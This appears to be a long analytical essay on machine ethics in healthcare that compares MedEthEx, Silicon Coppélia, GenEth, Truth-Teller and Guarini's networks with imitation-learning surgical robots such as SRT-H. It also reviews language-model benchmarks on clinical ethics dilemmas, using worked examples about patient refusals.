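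Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +2 for patient autonomy, accepting one that is less than fully autonomous scores +1, and trying again scores −1. Forcing treatment on the patient would score −2, but the designers excluded it as an option. Three levels of preventable harm, three levels of lost benefit and two kinds of refusal give 18 possible case profiles.

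The program learned from four of them. The scores below are for non-maleficence, beneficence and patient autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| A drug that would ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of a false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
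| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. In the first case, "accepting is preferable to trying again" is a positive example, and the same statement with the actions swapped is a negative one. The program begins with the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other, and then adds and tightens conditions until only the positive examples fit. It ended with four conditions. One action is preferable to another if it meets any of them:

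1. Its patient autonomy score is at least 3 higher.
2. Its non-maleficence score is at most 1 lower, its beneficence score at most 3 lower and its patient autonomy score at most 1 lower.
3. Its non-maleficence score is at least 1 higher and its patient autonomy score at most 2 lower.
4. Its beneficence score is at least 3 higher and its patient autonomy score at most 2 lower.

For this dilemma, the four conditions together mean that a health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

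In the case of the man with the facial growth, the doctor believes that depression explains the patient's refusal. Subtracting the scores for accepting the refusal from those for trying again gives 0 for non-maleficence, +4 for beneficence and −2 for patient autonomy. This meets the fourth condition, so trying again is preferable. Subtracting the other way round gives 0, −4 and +2, which meets none. The doctor should therefore talk to him once more, but may not operate against his will.

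The principle also gives the answers the researchers expected for the other 14 profiles. They took those answers from a book on medical decisions by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own team. Susan and Michael Anderson write in their chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection that the principle was implicit in the ethicists' judgments but that, as far as they know, nobody had stated it before. It is short enough that an ethicist could have written it down quickly. The method is the more interesting achievement, and it could be useful where there are too many duties and degrees for anyone to see the pattern.

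### Why adding up the scores gives a different rule

Joshua Lucas and Gary Comstock, who proposed the utilitarian HedonMed, describe the Andersons' approach as simple addition. In their example, a robot must decide whether to remind a patient called Edith to take her medicine. At first a delay does no harm. Reminding her scores 0, 0 and −1, a total of −1, and leaving her alone scores 0, 0 and 2, a total of 2, so the robot leaves her alone. Once missing the dose has become dangerous, reminding her scores 2, 2 and −1, a total of 3, so the robot reminds her.

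Under the learned rule, by contrast, the robot should never remind Edith if her refusal is fully autonomous, however dangerous the delay. MedEthEx represents such a refusal with a patient autonomy score of 2 for leaving her alone. That is 3 higher than the score for reminding her, which meets the rule's first condition. If she is merely distracted, leaving her alone should score 1, and the robot should remind her as soon as there is harm to prevent.

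The two methods also give different answers when a patient refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds. Addition gives trying again a total of 3 and accepting a total of −2, so by that method the doctor should challenge the refusal, but the ethicists say the doctor must accept it. Across all 18 profiles, addition gives the same answer as the learned rule in ten, a tie in two and the opposite answer in six, all of which are fully autonomous refusals.

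Giving the duties different weights does not solve the problem. Let N be the weight of non-maleficence and P the weight of patient autonomy. Under the principle, the health worker should try again when a less than fully autonomous refusal would allow some harm, even if no benefit is at stake. Trying again then gains 2N and loses 2P, so N must be greater than P. The health worker should also accept a fully autonomous refusal that would allow severe harm. Trying again would then gain 4N and lose 3P, so 4N must be less than 3P. No positive weights satisfy both requirements. Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights cannot express how the duties are related, which is true for their 18 profiles.

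A designer could still use addition by scoring fully autonomous refusals much higher than 2, but that score would in effect be an absolute rule.

### EthEl and GenEth

The Andersons then used the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time of each dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do, the greatest benefit that taking it could bring, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the benefit to be lost. The score for reminding the patient rises as time passes. EthEl reminds the patient when the principle favours it, and if the patient keeps refusing, it eventually notifies a member of staff, a step that takes the place of "trying again" in the original dilemma.

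The Andersons also installed EthEl in the small humanoid robot that Kochetkova describes. It can find the patient, bring the medicine, hold a simple conversation and email a member of staff. They believe it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide what to do. They imagine a later version that would use its principle for every decision, including when to recharge, since it could not fetch a nurse with a flat battery. An ethical principle can therefore call for actions as well as forbid them. When a surgical robot chooses to check its camera before a difficult step, that may matter as much to the patient as a rule about where it may cut.

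MedEthEx and EthEl both relied on duties and a scale that their designers had chosen in advance. GenEth, a later program, tries to discover these by questioning an ethicist:

1. The ethicist describes a dilemma, the possible actions and the preferable one.
2. The program asks which morally relevant feature one action has and the other lacks, and infers a duty to maximise or minimise it.
3. It asks for a case in which the opposite action would be right.
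4. It asks whether the new case involves another feature or only a different degree of the first one.
5. It refines its principle and looks for contradictions.

A contradiction arises when two cases have the same scores but the ethicist gives opposite answers. If both answers are correct, GenEth must be missing a feature or using too coarse a scale. Suppose an ethicist says that a surgeon may enlarge an incision to stop bleeding in one patient but not in another, although the harms and benefits are the same. GenEth would prompt the ethicist for the difference, and the ethicist might answer that the second patient had refused a larger incision in advance. GenEth would then add a duty to respect advance refusals, even if its designers had not thought of one.

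The Andersons expect ethicists to learn from such contradictions, and they would keep machines away from any dilemma on which ethicists disagree. They also want a principle that can rank any number of actions. This requires preference to be transitive, meaning that if one action is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

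The rule from MedEthEx fails this test in the gallbladder case. Suppose a designer follows the order of expected harm and gives partial removal a non-maleficence score of 0, cutting now a 1 and calling a surgeon a 2, with equal scores on the other duties. The second condition allows a non-maleficence score that is 1 lower, so cutting now ties with both partial removal and calling a surgeon, even though calling a surgeon beats partial removal. The rule therefore gives no consistent ranking, and it lets the robot cut when a safer option is available.

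The fault comes from how the rule was learned. Non-maleficence scores in the original dilemma never differed by exactly 1, so no example ruled out the faulty result, and the learning program treats an area without counterexamples as safe. More cases could repair the rule. The scale also has no separate place for probability, which Jeremy, despite its faults, did take into account for each result. Somebody must therefore decide whether a 5% chance of a severe injury counts as 0, −1 or −2.

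### Silicon Coppélia's six cases

Silicon Coppélia is a program that models emotions and decisions. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, designed a moral reasoner to connect to it, and van Rysewyk and Pontier present the results in their 2015 collection under the name Silicon Coppélia. The reasoner stores a weight for each duty and a belief between −1 and 1 about how far each action serves that duty. For each action, it multiplies each belief by that duty's weight and adds up the products, then chooses the action with the highest total.

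The researchers tested the reasoner on six cases of refused treatment. Four are the cases MedEthEx learned from. In the other two, one patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic out of an irrational fear of medicines, and another refuses, on religious grounds, an antibiotic that would prevent mild complications. The reasoner gave the expected answer in all six cases. Van Rysewyk and Pontier report that its answers matched the decisions of medical professionals. But the expected answers come from Buchanan and Brock's book, and Pontier and Hoorn more accurately describe them as the analysis of expert ethicists.

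The table combines the published results for two of the cases, the religious refusal of a life-saving antibiotic and the refusal of surgery on a facial growth.

| Case and action | Patient autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic: try again | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Antibiotic: accept | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.70 |
| Facial growth: try again | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
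| Facial growth: accept | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.04 |

The 2015 chapter leaves out the weights, but a reader can estimate them from these figures. The two rows for trying again differ only in non-maleficence, so its weight is about 0.76 − 0.04 = 0.72. Without its bonus of 2, the total for accepting the antibiotic refusal would be −0.3. Adding this to 0.76 cancels the two harm-related duties and leaves 0.46, which is half the weight of patient autonomy, so that weight is about 0.92. The facial growth case then gives beneficence a weight of about 0.50.

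Pontier and Hoorn list the weights as 1 for patient autonomy, 0.74 for non-maleficence and 0.52 for beneficence. Some of the printed totals do not quite match these weights. Accepting the antibiotic refusal should total 1.74, not 1.70, and trying again in the facial growth case should total 0.02, not 0.04. The figures for the virus and irrational fear cases are also slightly off. None of the errors changes an answer, but the facial growth case is very close, and the reasoner would accept the refusal if the weight of beneficence were below 0.50.

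The bonus, which adds 2 to an action's total whenever the action fully respects patient autonomy, matters more. The researchers added it because without it, accepting the religious refusal totals −0.3 and trying again totals 0.76, so the reasoner would challenge a refusal that the ethicists say the health worker must respect. With the bonus, accepting totals 1.70. Trying again can never total more than 0.76, so the reasoner will always accept a fully autonomous refusal in this dilemma. Weighing the duties alone gives the wrong answer in this case, and the reasoner gets the right one only because its designers wrote it in.

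Pontier and Hoorn accept that this partly supports the claim that linear weights are not enough. But they also question the ethicists' answer, because most lay people might want to challenge a refusal that will lead to death, and a religious leader may have pressured the patient. They add that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would get the same three scores as the religious refusal, although active euthanasia is illegal in many countries.

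The six matches are weak evidence that the reasoner would handle a seventh case well. Its designers ranked the duties by following the Andersons' principle, which a program had learned from four of the same six cases, and they took the beliefs about each action from the same book as the answers. Many other weights would have done equally well. With patient autonomy at 1, setting the other two duties to 0.6 also gives six matches. So does a weight of 0.45 for non-maleficence and 0.6 for beneficence, which reverses the order the designers considered correct for those two duties.

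A better test is to run the reasoner on all 18 MedEthEx profiles, where it agrees with the learned principle on 17. The exception is a refusal that is not fully autonomous and would allow some harm but lose no other benefit, for example when a false rumour leads a patient to turn down a drug that prevents a mild complication. Trying again to change the patient's mind totals −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.74 = −0.13 and accepting the refusal totals 0.13, so the reasoner accepts it. The principle requires another attempt, because under it any preventable harm is enough reason to try again. The reasoner could match the principle here only if non-maleficence weighed more than patient autonomy, and its designers had ruled that out because of the same principle.

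In a later paper, *Moral Coppélia*, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues treat patient autonomy as both self-determination and making a meaningful choice, and they add emotional states and personality to the reasoner. On this view, a man who refuses surgery out of despair may be determining his own treatment without making a meaningful choice.

MedEthEx never got beyond an early prototype, and a group in Munich has since built an adviser with a wider range. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes an algorithm that gives advice on various moral dilemmas in medical institutions. The project to build a prototype has now finished. According to its IEAI page, also titled *METHAD*, the researchers tried several forms of reinforcement learning on cases inspired by hospital situations, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers goals from behaviour. Both MedEthEx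 and METHAD advise people who can then think the matter over, which is much easier than deciding in the middle of an operation.

### Whether "needed exceptions" begs the question

The Andersons prefer several duties to a single one partly because this allows for "needed exceptions". Promoting a patient's welfare is usually right, for example, but they would make an exception when a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. Lucas and Comstock suspect that this begs the question against utilitarians, who doubt that some of these exceptions are justified. Lucas and Comstock think a theory should settle which exceptions are needed, and that letting intuitions overrule the theory may be no advantage in the long run.

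They support this by contrasting Ross's duties, which he thought were self-evident, like the axioms of geometry, with HedonMed's everyday rules, which it could drop if they stopped producing good results.

The Andersons have a reasonable answer in reflective equilibrium, a method they borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* explains that the method starts from intuitions about particular cases, generalises from them, tests the generalisation on further cases and repeats the process. An exception that fits no sensible principle might then be given up. But the software does only part of this. Inductive logic programming has to fit every judgment it receives, and it cannot identify one of them as a prejudice. GenEth can reveal that two judgments conflict, but the ethicist must decide whether to withdraw one or take the easier option of adding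 a new feature that saves both.

Lucas and Comstock also weaken their case by misdescribing their opponents. They say that EthEl stops calculating once it reaches a conclusion that contradicts a prima facie duty, and that these duties are absolute. A prima facie duty is by definition not absolute, and in all four training cases the recommended action violates at least one duty. Their own argument also assumes from the start that happiness is the only good, which a follower of Ross could equally call question-begging. They agree that a moral theory should start from considered judgments, so the remaining dispute is whether the theory may eventually overrule those judgments. Their objection is logically sound, but it gives a hospital little reason to prefer HedonMed.

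Hooker and Kim object on deontological grounds. They doubt that ethicists' intuitions are reliable enough to train a machine, and they cite a review that found little difference between professional ethicists and other people. They admit in a footnote that the review compared ethicists' behaviour with their beliefs and did not test their intuitions directly. They also argue that keeping machines away from disputed dilemmas does not solve the problem, because a machine may face one anyway and not choosing is itself a choice. This argument is stronger in surgery than in a care home, since a patient may bleed to death while the robot abstains.

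Their other objection is that the penalty for violating someone's autonomy would have to grow with the number of people who benefit. Suppose that sending an innocent manager to prison would benefit 10,000 shareholders by one unit each. To prevent this, the score for violating her autonomy would have to be −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This is a good objection to adding up scores, but the rule that MedEthEx learned does not add them. Its first condition protects a fully autonomous refusal however much good the alternative would do, and a similar condition could protect the manager.

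### The refused open operation

In the dilemmas so far, the patient is awake and the most intrusive thing anyone may do is ask again. Surgery removes the safeguard of being able to ask the patient. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (Rudzicz and Saqur, 2020) cites the observation that patient autonomy is continuously present in most of medicine but not in surgery, because a patient under anaesthesia cannot share in decisions.

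Suppose a robot is removing a woman's gallbladder through short incisions. Her surgeon had explained that serious bleeding sometimes makes it safer to open the abdomen, and that she could die if she refused this. She understood and refused open surgery. Now she is under anaesthesia and bleeding. Continuing through the short incisions might stop the bleeding, but it carries a greater risk of death than opening her abdomen.

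Nobody can ask the patient now, so the surgical team must either keep to her refusal or override it, instead of choosing between accepting it and trying again to persuade her. Overriding it is forced treatment, which was excluded from MedEthEx, so a program that follows its rule has been given no examples of it. The rule still gives an answer if forced surgery gets the lowest score for patient autonomy. Opening then scores −2 on autonomy and +2 on each of the other two duties, while continuing scores +2 on autonomy and −2 on each of the others. Continuing is 4 points ahead on autonomy, so the rule's first condition decides in its favour. That seems a fair extension of the principle, because a refusal that should stop a doctor from even arguing with the patient should also stop a robot from cutting her open.

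Weighted addition alone favors opening the abdomen. With Pontier and Hoorn's weights and a patient autonomy score of −1 for forced surgery, opening totals 0.26 and continuing totals −0.26. The bonus for fully respecting patient autonomy raises continuing to 1.74 and reverses the result, so the added rule again provides the protection.

Suppose instead that her refusal was less than fully autonomous, perhaps because she believed a false rumour that nobody survives open surgery. While she was awake, the obvious response was to correct the mistake. Once she is under anaesthesia, the two programs give different answers. Silicon Coppélia no longer applies the bonus, so opening scores higher (0.26) than continuing (−0.76). The rule from MedEthEx still favours continuing, because continuing scores 1 for patient autonomy and opening scores −2, a difference of 3. No ethicist gave MedEthEx that answer.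 The program would be applying a condition learned from conversations to a case of forced surgery, and its output would give no sign that the result was doubtful. A designer should make the robot check whether a case resembles any that the rule has covered, and hand over to a surgeon if it does not.

Ross would leave the decision to the surgeon's judgment, but his list of duties includes fidelity, which both programs leave out. If the surgeon promised the patient not to open her abdomen, fidelity also favours continuing. A fixed rule against any step that the patient has refused gives the same answer. So does HERA, the double-effect program, if its designer scores a wound made without consent as a harm.

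A robot that minimised expected harm would need to assign a number to the harm of operating on the patient against her will. If continuing carried 20 more units of expected harm than opening her abdomen, the robot would open it unless the violation harmed her by more than 20 units. HedonMed would make this calculation and might well override her, since she would lose much more happiness by dying than by waking up angry. A utilitarian who follows everyday rules would probably respect the refusal, to keep other patients' trust.

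Hooker and Kim suggest a more precise way to read her refusal. They treat a person's decision as an action plan, meaning an action and the conditions under which the person intends to take it. If someone plans to cross the road when no cars are coming, pulling her out of the path of a car does not interfere with her plan. Likewise, if the patient had refused open surgery only to avoid a scar, and nobody had mentioned bleeding, opening her abdomen to save her life might not conflict with her decision. But she was told about bleeding and refused anyway, so opening her abdomen does conflict with her decision.

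The main theories therefore mostly agree about this patient, apart from a utilitarianism that judges each act separately. They agree less about patients whose refusal was confused or did not cover the emergency, and such patients are probably more common. During the operation, a robot can do little to find out what such a patient would have wanted.

The "trying again" has to happen before the anaesthetic. Rudzicz and Saqur reproduce a list of questions to ask before a decision, including what outcome to expect from each option and what everyone involved understands about the medical facts. For this operation, the surgeon should ask whether the patient would still refuse if she were bleeding and likely to die, and should look into any fear or misunderstanding behind her answer. The robot's record should then include the conditions of her refusal, because a single box marked "refused" would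 not distinguish "no open surgery, even to save my life" from "no open surgery just to save time".

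## Learning from cases and from surgeons' demonstrations

Fixed rules, sums of expected harm and weighted duties are all top-down methods, in which people choose the moral standard and the machine applies it. Even MedEthEx, which learned its principle from four cases, scored those cases on duties that its designers had picked. In a bottom-up method, people give the machine examples of good judgment or good surgery, and it finds the pattern. Some of the most capable experimental surgical robots now learn this way, although their builders chose the method to cope with soft tissue, not for ethical reasons.

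### Comparing dilemmas

Ethicists sometimes approach a hard case by comparing it with easier ones, a method called casuistry. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, describe a version by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. The reasoner lists the relevant principles, the options, and the morally important ways cases of this type differ. The reasoner then finds a paradigm for each option, meaning a case in which that option would be justified, and checks which paradigm the present case most resembles.

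For the gallbladder case, a paradigm for cutting now might be an operation with both ducts clearly visible. A paradigm for partial removal might be dense inflammation with no other surgeon in the building, and one for calling a surgeon might be unclear anatomy with a colleague next door. The gallbladder case most resembles the paradigm for calling. The method reaches this answer without probabilities, but it doesn't specify exactly how long the wait for the colleague would have to be before partial removal became the closer match.

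McLaren and Ashley's program, Truth-Teller, automated only the comparison of cases, and only for dilemmas about telling the truth. A person entered each case as a network of people, relationships, possible actions and reasons. The program matched the reasons in two cases, marked which were stronger, selected the ones worth mentioning and wrote a short text. One text compares Victor, a young lawyer who has never handled the kind of transaction his client needs, with Terry, a children's baseball coach who discovers that his star player is over the age limit. Fairness is a reason for both men to tell the truth. The program rated that reason as stronger for Victor because a lawyer owes a client more than a coach owes the other teams.

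Five ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons and two by human writers on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing which were which. The program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, against 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8 for the human texts. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only two human texts, about different pairs of cases. Several ethicists also complained that the program's comparisons included no "what if" questions, which surgeons have to ask all the time.

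Truth-Teller is only partly bottom-up, because its designers sorted every reason under fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit or avoiding harm before it made any comparisons. It also never recommended an action.

### Guarini's network

In work that includes *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained simple neural networks on short descriptions of killing and letting die. The networks learned to classify cases as acceptable or not without being given any stated principle.

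Guarini was examining moral particularism, the view that good moral judgment does not depend on general principles, because a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as a forefather of this view and quotes his remark that "judgment depends on perception", an attractive idea for a robot that works from camera images.

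The networks lend particularism some support, since they sorted cases without rules, but correcting them is harder. If a network wrongly classifies a killing as acceptable, people can test the verdict with contrast cases, which are pairs that differ in a single feature. They must then decide whether that feature ought to matter. This is a question about a general standard, and the network has no mechanism for considering it. Guarini concluded that particularists may underestimate the role of some kinds of principle. He also doubted the suggestion by Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, that neural networks show how people could classify situations without principles.

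The same difficulty would arise after a surgical accident. If a robot that learned from examples clips too close to the main bile duct, engineers can add new examples, but they must first decide whether the mistake was in the distance, the angle or the choice of tube.

### How SRT-H learns to operate

Unlike Guarini's networks, which learned verdicts, current surgical robots learn movements. The best-known example is SRT-H, which Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested on the middle part of a gallbladder removal. It controls a da Vinci robot with nobody at the console. In 17 steps, it grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on the cystic duct and three on the artery beside it, and cuts each tube between the clips.

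SRT-H learns by imitation. Engineers record people operating the robot, then train a policy, which is a function from what the robot sees to what it does. In the simplest form of imitation learning, there are N recorded moments, each with an image oᵢ and the movement aᵢ that the person made. Training adjusts the policy π to make this average as small as possible:

(1/N) × [d(π(o₁), a₁) + d(π(o₂), a₂) + … + d(π(o_N), a_N)]

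Here d measures how far the policy's movement is from the person's.

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the recordings total about 17 hours and cover 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. Annotators divided the recordings into roughly 16,000 short sequences and labelled each with the step in progress. The *SRT-H* (2025) project page lists about 18,000 demonstrations.

The system has two policies. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the last five images from the main camera and outputs the next step (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a corrective instruction (such as "move right arm to the right"). The low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the next step if it is off. It uses this input and images from the main camera and the robot's two wrist cameras to generate about two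 seconds of movement.

To teach the robot to correct mistakes, the operators recorded separate demonstrations in which they deliberately put it into a bad position, for instance with the clipper out of line, and then showed how to recover. Axel Krieger, one of the developers, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that this meant predicting how the robot might fail and adding those failures to the data by hand.

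SRT-H then operated on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed every step on all eight, while people reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. ZME Science reports about six self-corrections per procedure. In one, the clip applier was closing on both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirected it to a single tube. That policy predicted the next step with 97% accuracy and the need for a correction with 95%, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. SRT-H moved more smoothly than the one surgeon the team compared it with but took nearly 41% longer. Krieger says the team ran it slowly so they could intervene.

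Self-correction matters because small errors add up. If each of 17 steps failed 3% of the time and the robot could not retry, it would finish only about 60% of its operations (0.97¹⁷). Retrying works for errors such as a missed grasp, but not for irreversible ones such as a cut through the wrong duct.

Eight successes are also weak evidence about rare disasters. A robot with a 5% risk of cutting the wrong duct, as in the gallbladder case, would still have a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of completing eight operations without doing so. Researchers would need about 600 operations in a row without such an injury to be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.5%. Other learned policies have done less well than SRT-H, though on different tasks. In *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026), the best method completed 60% of attempts at a needle-handling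 task and 80% at a tissue task.

### Where the robot's caution comes from

SRT-H has no rule against cutting the main bile duct and no component that estimates how much harm a cut would do. Any caution it shows comes from the people it copied. In Moor's scheme, it is at most an implicit ethical agent.

The training formula has no term for harm, so a two-millimetre deviation counts the same in empty space as beside the main bile duct. Surgeons tend to slow down near dangerous structures, and a robot can learn to slow down in the same places, but it learns this as part of the movement, without learning the reason. Engineers could give errors near the duct a larger penalty, but someone would have to decide how much larger. That is the same judgment needed to assign 60 units of harm in the gallbladder case.

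Surgeons' habits reflect long experience of what injures patients, and nobody has written all of it down. A robot that learns by copying a good surgeon may therefore avoid an injury that nobody thought to write a rule against.

However, recordings of instruments leave out much of what surgeons do for moral reasons. Surgeons discuss consent with the patient before the operation. Asking a colleague for help is not an instrument movement, so option C would appear in the data only as a recording that breaks off. If the engineers discard incomplete recordings, the robot will learn only from surgeons who carried on. The pigs were also dead, so the operators may have been less careful than they would be with a living patient.

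Newer projects draw on a wider range of examples. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses open-source surgical videos, and *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) teaches a robot to remove an appendix without demonstrations recorded on a robot. Examples from real operations would show how surgeons behave when a patient is at risk, but they would also include shortcuts and bad habits. A hospital that bought a robot trained on them could hardly find out which surgeons those habits came from.

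Surgeons also disagree. Suppose that in the gallbladder case with inflamed ducts, 60% of the recorded surgeons cut and 40% called a colleague. A policy that copies the most common response will cut every time, while one that reproduces the whole range of responses will cut in a random 60% of such patients. Neither policy accounts for the 5% risk or the harm of the injury. Averaging the surgeons' movements would be worse, because if half of them pass an artery on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through it. Engineers can prevent that mistake, but they cannot tell from the recordings which of two common practices is better for the patient.

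### Explanations and rare cases

SRT-H's high-level policy gives its instructions in words, so a surgeon can see what the robot is about to do and override it by voice or touchscreen. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* calls the robot's decisions interpretable for this reason. An instruction such as "clip left tube" shows what the robot will do, but not why it chose the left tube. The explanation would be that people usually clipped the left tube when the camera showed something similar. Bendel's annotated decision tree records why each branch is there, though it is a far cruder guide to action.

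*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* breaks surgeons' expertise into an understanding of the scene, patterns of attention and "transparent action selection logic". In trials on living subjects, the system controlled the view throughout complete soft-tissue operations. The view was consistently better than with human assistance, and the perceived workload was lower. Because the system only provides the view, most of its mistakes would be easier to correct than a wrong cut.

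Explanation matters most when the robot encounters something unfamiliar, and 34 gallbladders are a small sample of anatomy. If one animal in a hundred had an extra duct in an unusual place, there would be a 71% chance that none of the 34 had it (0.99³⁴). A robot that only imitates will treat the extra duct like whatever it most resembles in the recordings. Its training in recovering from mistakes won't necessarily help either, since it covers mistakes the developers foresaw.

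ZME Science reports that the SRT-H team is considering uncertainty estimates that would flag when the robot might be confused. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a related method in STAR, an earlier robot that shares control with the surgeon according to how certain it is.

If an imitating policy assigns 95% to "clip left tube", it estimates how often the demonstrators would have clipped the left tube on seeing such an image. That figure matches the probability that the left tube is the cystic duct only if the demonstrators were right about the anatomy and the new patient resembles the earlier ones. In the gallbladder case, the robot needs the probability that the tube is the cystic duct, so a separate system would have to estimate it.

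### Adding rules to a learned policy

Engineers can combine learning from examples with explicit rules. They can place a hard constraint, such as a no-go zone, between the low-level policy and the motors, so that the software blocks a forbidden movement regardless of its source. They can also check the instructions that the high-level policy sends to the low-level one. SRT-H uses a limited vocabulary for these instructions, so a simple program could reject any instruction to cut a tube before it has been clipped, or to perform a step that the patient has not agreed to.

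*SurgeCount* (2026) combines the two in a robot that counts surgical sponges, which can seriously harm a patient if left inside the body. A general-purpose learned policy handles the soft, overlapping sponges. Because this policy may reconsider a subtask before finishing it, the designers added a protocol, written by a human operator, that governs the order of the work.

*RoboAssist* (2026), which tests a humanoid surgical assistant, also provides some evidence for a separate safety check. A supervising program raised the rate of successful protective responses from 40% to 100% in places the robot's vision did not cover. This was a test of physical protection, and a program that checked consent or weighed a patient's refusal would need much more information.

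A check is useful only if it can be right when the policy is wrong. If both use the same software to identify the duct from the same image, they will make the same mistake, so an independent measurement would help more than another rule. Blocking a movement can also put the robot in a situation that never arose in the demonstrations, and the policy may keep pushing in the same direction. Developers would need to also record demonstrations of recovering from blocked movements, or program the robot to call a surgeon after a set number of attempts.

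### Language models on clinical ethics cases

Another possible check is a large language model, which learns mostly from human writing and can discuss a case in moral terms. Researchers have tested such models on medical ethics, with mixed results.

*PrinciplismQA* (2025) contains about 3,600 questions based on textbooks and published clinical cases. On practical dilemmas, most models gave technically correct information but missed the conflict of principles that an ethics consultant would have flagged. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked models about reproductive ethics under Chinese regulations. The models' answers showed a good deal of knowledge but poor logical consistency, and all the models did badly at citing the relevant rules and expressing empathy. Xu and colleagues judged them unsafe for counselling patients without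 supervision.

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas without an agreed right answer. Each offers two medically reasonable recommendations that serve different principles, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient leave. Twelve models answered every case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered once each.

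The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Eleven of the twelve models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and the models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. Rewording a case changed fewer than 9% of answers in the three models tested this way, while reversing its moral content changed 23%. The models also discussed most of the values on both sides before choosing, unlike those in *PrinciplismQA*. This may be partly because the models were newer, but a conflict is also easier to notice when the question states both options.

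To estimate each model's priorities, Chandak and colleagues fitted a weight w to each of the four principles:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Here p is the share of answers for the first option. A, B, N and J stand for patient autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Each Δ, from −2 to 2, measures how much better the first option serves one of these principles. When the weights are converted into shares that add up to 100%, patient autonomy has 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Eight models fell within the range of individual physicians. For the other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro, the share for patient autonomy was only 6.1% to 12.8%.

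A check based on one of those four would be poor protection for the woman who refused open surgery. However, the figures are less exact than they look. When other physicians relabelled which principles each option served, only two of the twelve models kept the same full ranking of the four principles. The formula also relies on weighted addition, which could not reproduce the MedEthEx principle.

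Work on scarce treatments suggests that models do not lean towards consequences, although the low weight some of them give to patient autonomy might imply that they do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom had a harmful habit such as heavy drinking. People and models rated that patient's responsibility for the habit almost identically, at 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random and called it unfair to decide by behaviour. Extended reasoning made the models hold patients more responsible but, if anything, pushed them further towards random choice.

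A consequentialist would want to know whether continued drinking might damage the new kidney, so the models' answer looks more like it is based on a duty of equal treatment than on an estimate of results. But a consequentialist could also accept a random choice when both patients would benefit equally.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models more readily endorsed harming someone for the greater good after discussing a dilemma together, though the dilemmas were general rather than clinical. Chandak and colleagues raise the idea of using a jury of several models to bring in a wider range of values. But if the models discuss a case before voting, they might all become more willing to sacrifice the patient's wishes. Hospitals could also try to steer a model with written principles, which is the subject of *MedConstBench* (2026), although Chandak and colleagues cite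 evidence that steering has limited effect.

### How much of this applies to a robot

In these tests, the model is given a written description of what is wrong with the patient and what the patient wants, usually with only two or three options to choose from. The tests leave out the hardest part of a surgical robot's problem, which is to work out from moving images that there is a choice to make at all. SRT-H contains a small language model, but it only turns instructions such as "clip left tube" into numbers that the low-level policy can use, and plays no part in judging consent or harm.

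A more capable model could help with questions already stated in words, such as whether the consent form covers a proposed step. It could not make the 5% estimate in the gallbladder case more accurate by reasoning about ethics. It might also be too slow for a robot that chooses a new instruction every three seconds, unless it checked the plan in advance and stepped in only just before a few irreversible steps, such as cuts.

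Chandak and colleagues' worry about consistency applies more directly to robots. They point out that patients can now get a second opinion from a doctor with different values, whereas one widely used model would give everyone the same advice. A patient who thinks her surgeon is too ready to cut can go to another surgeon, but if thousands of robots ran the same learned policy, she could change hospitals and still be treated by a robot with the same tendency.

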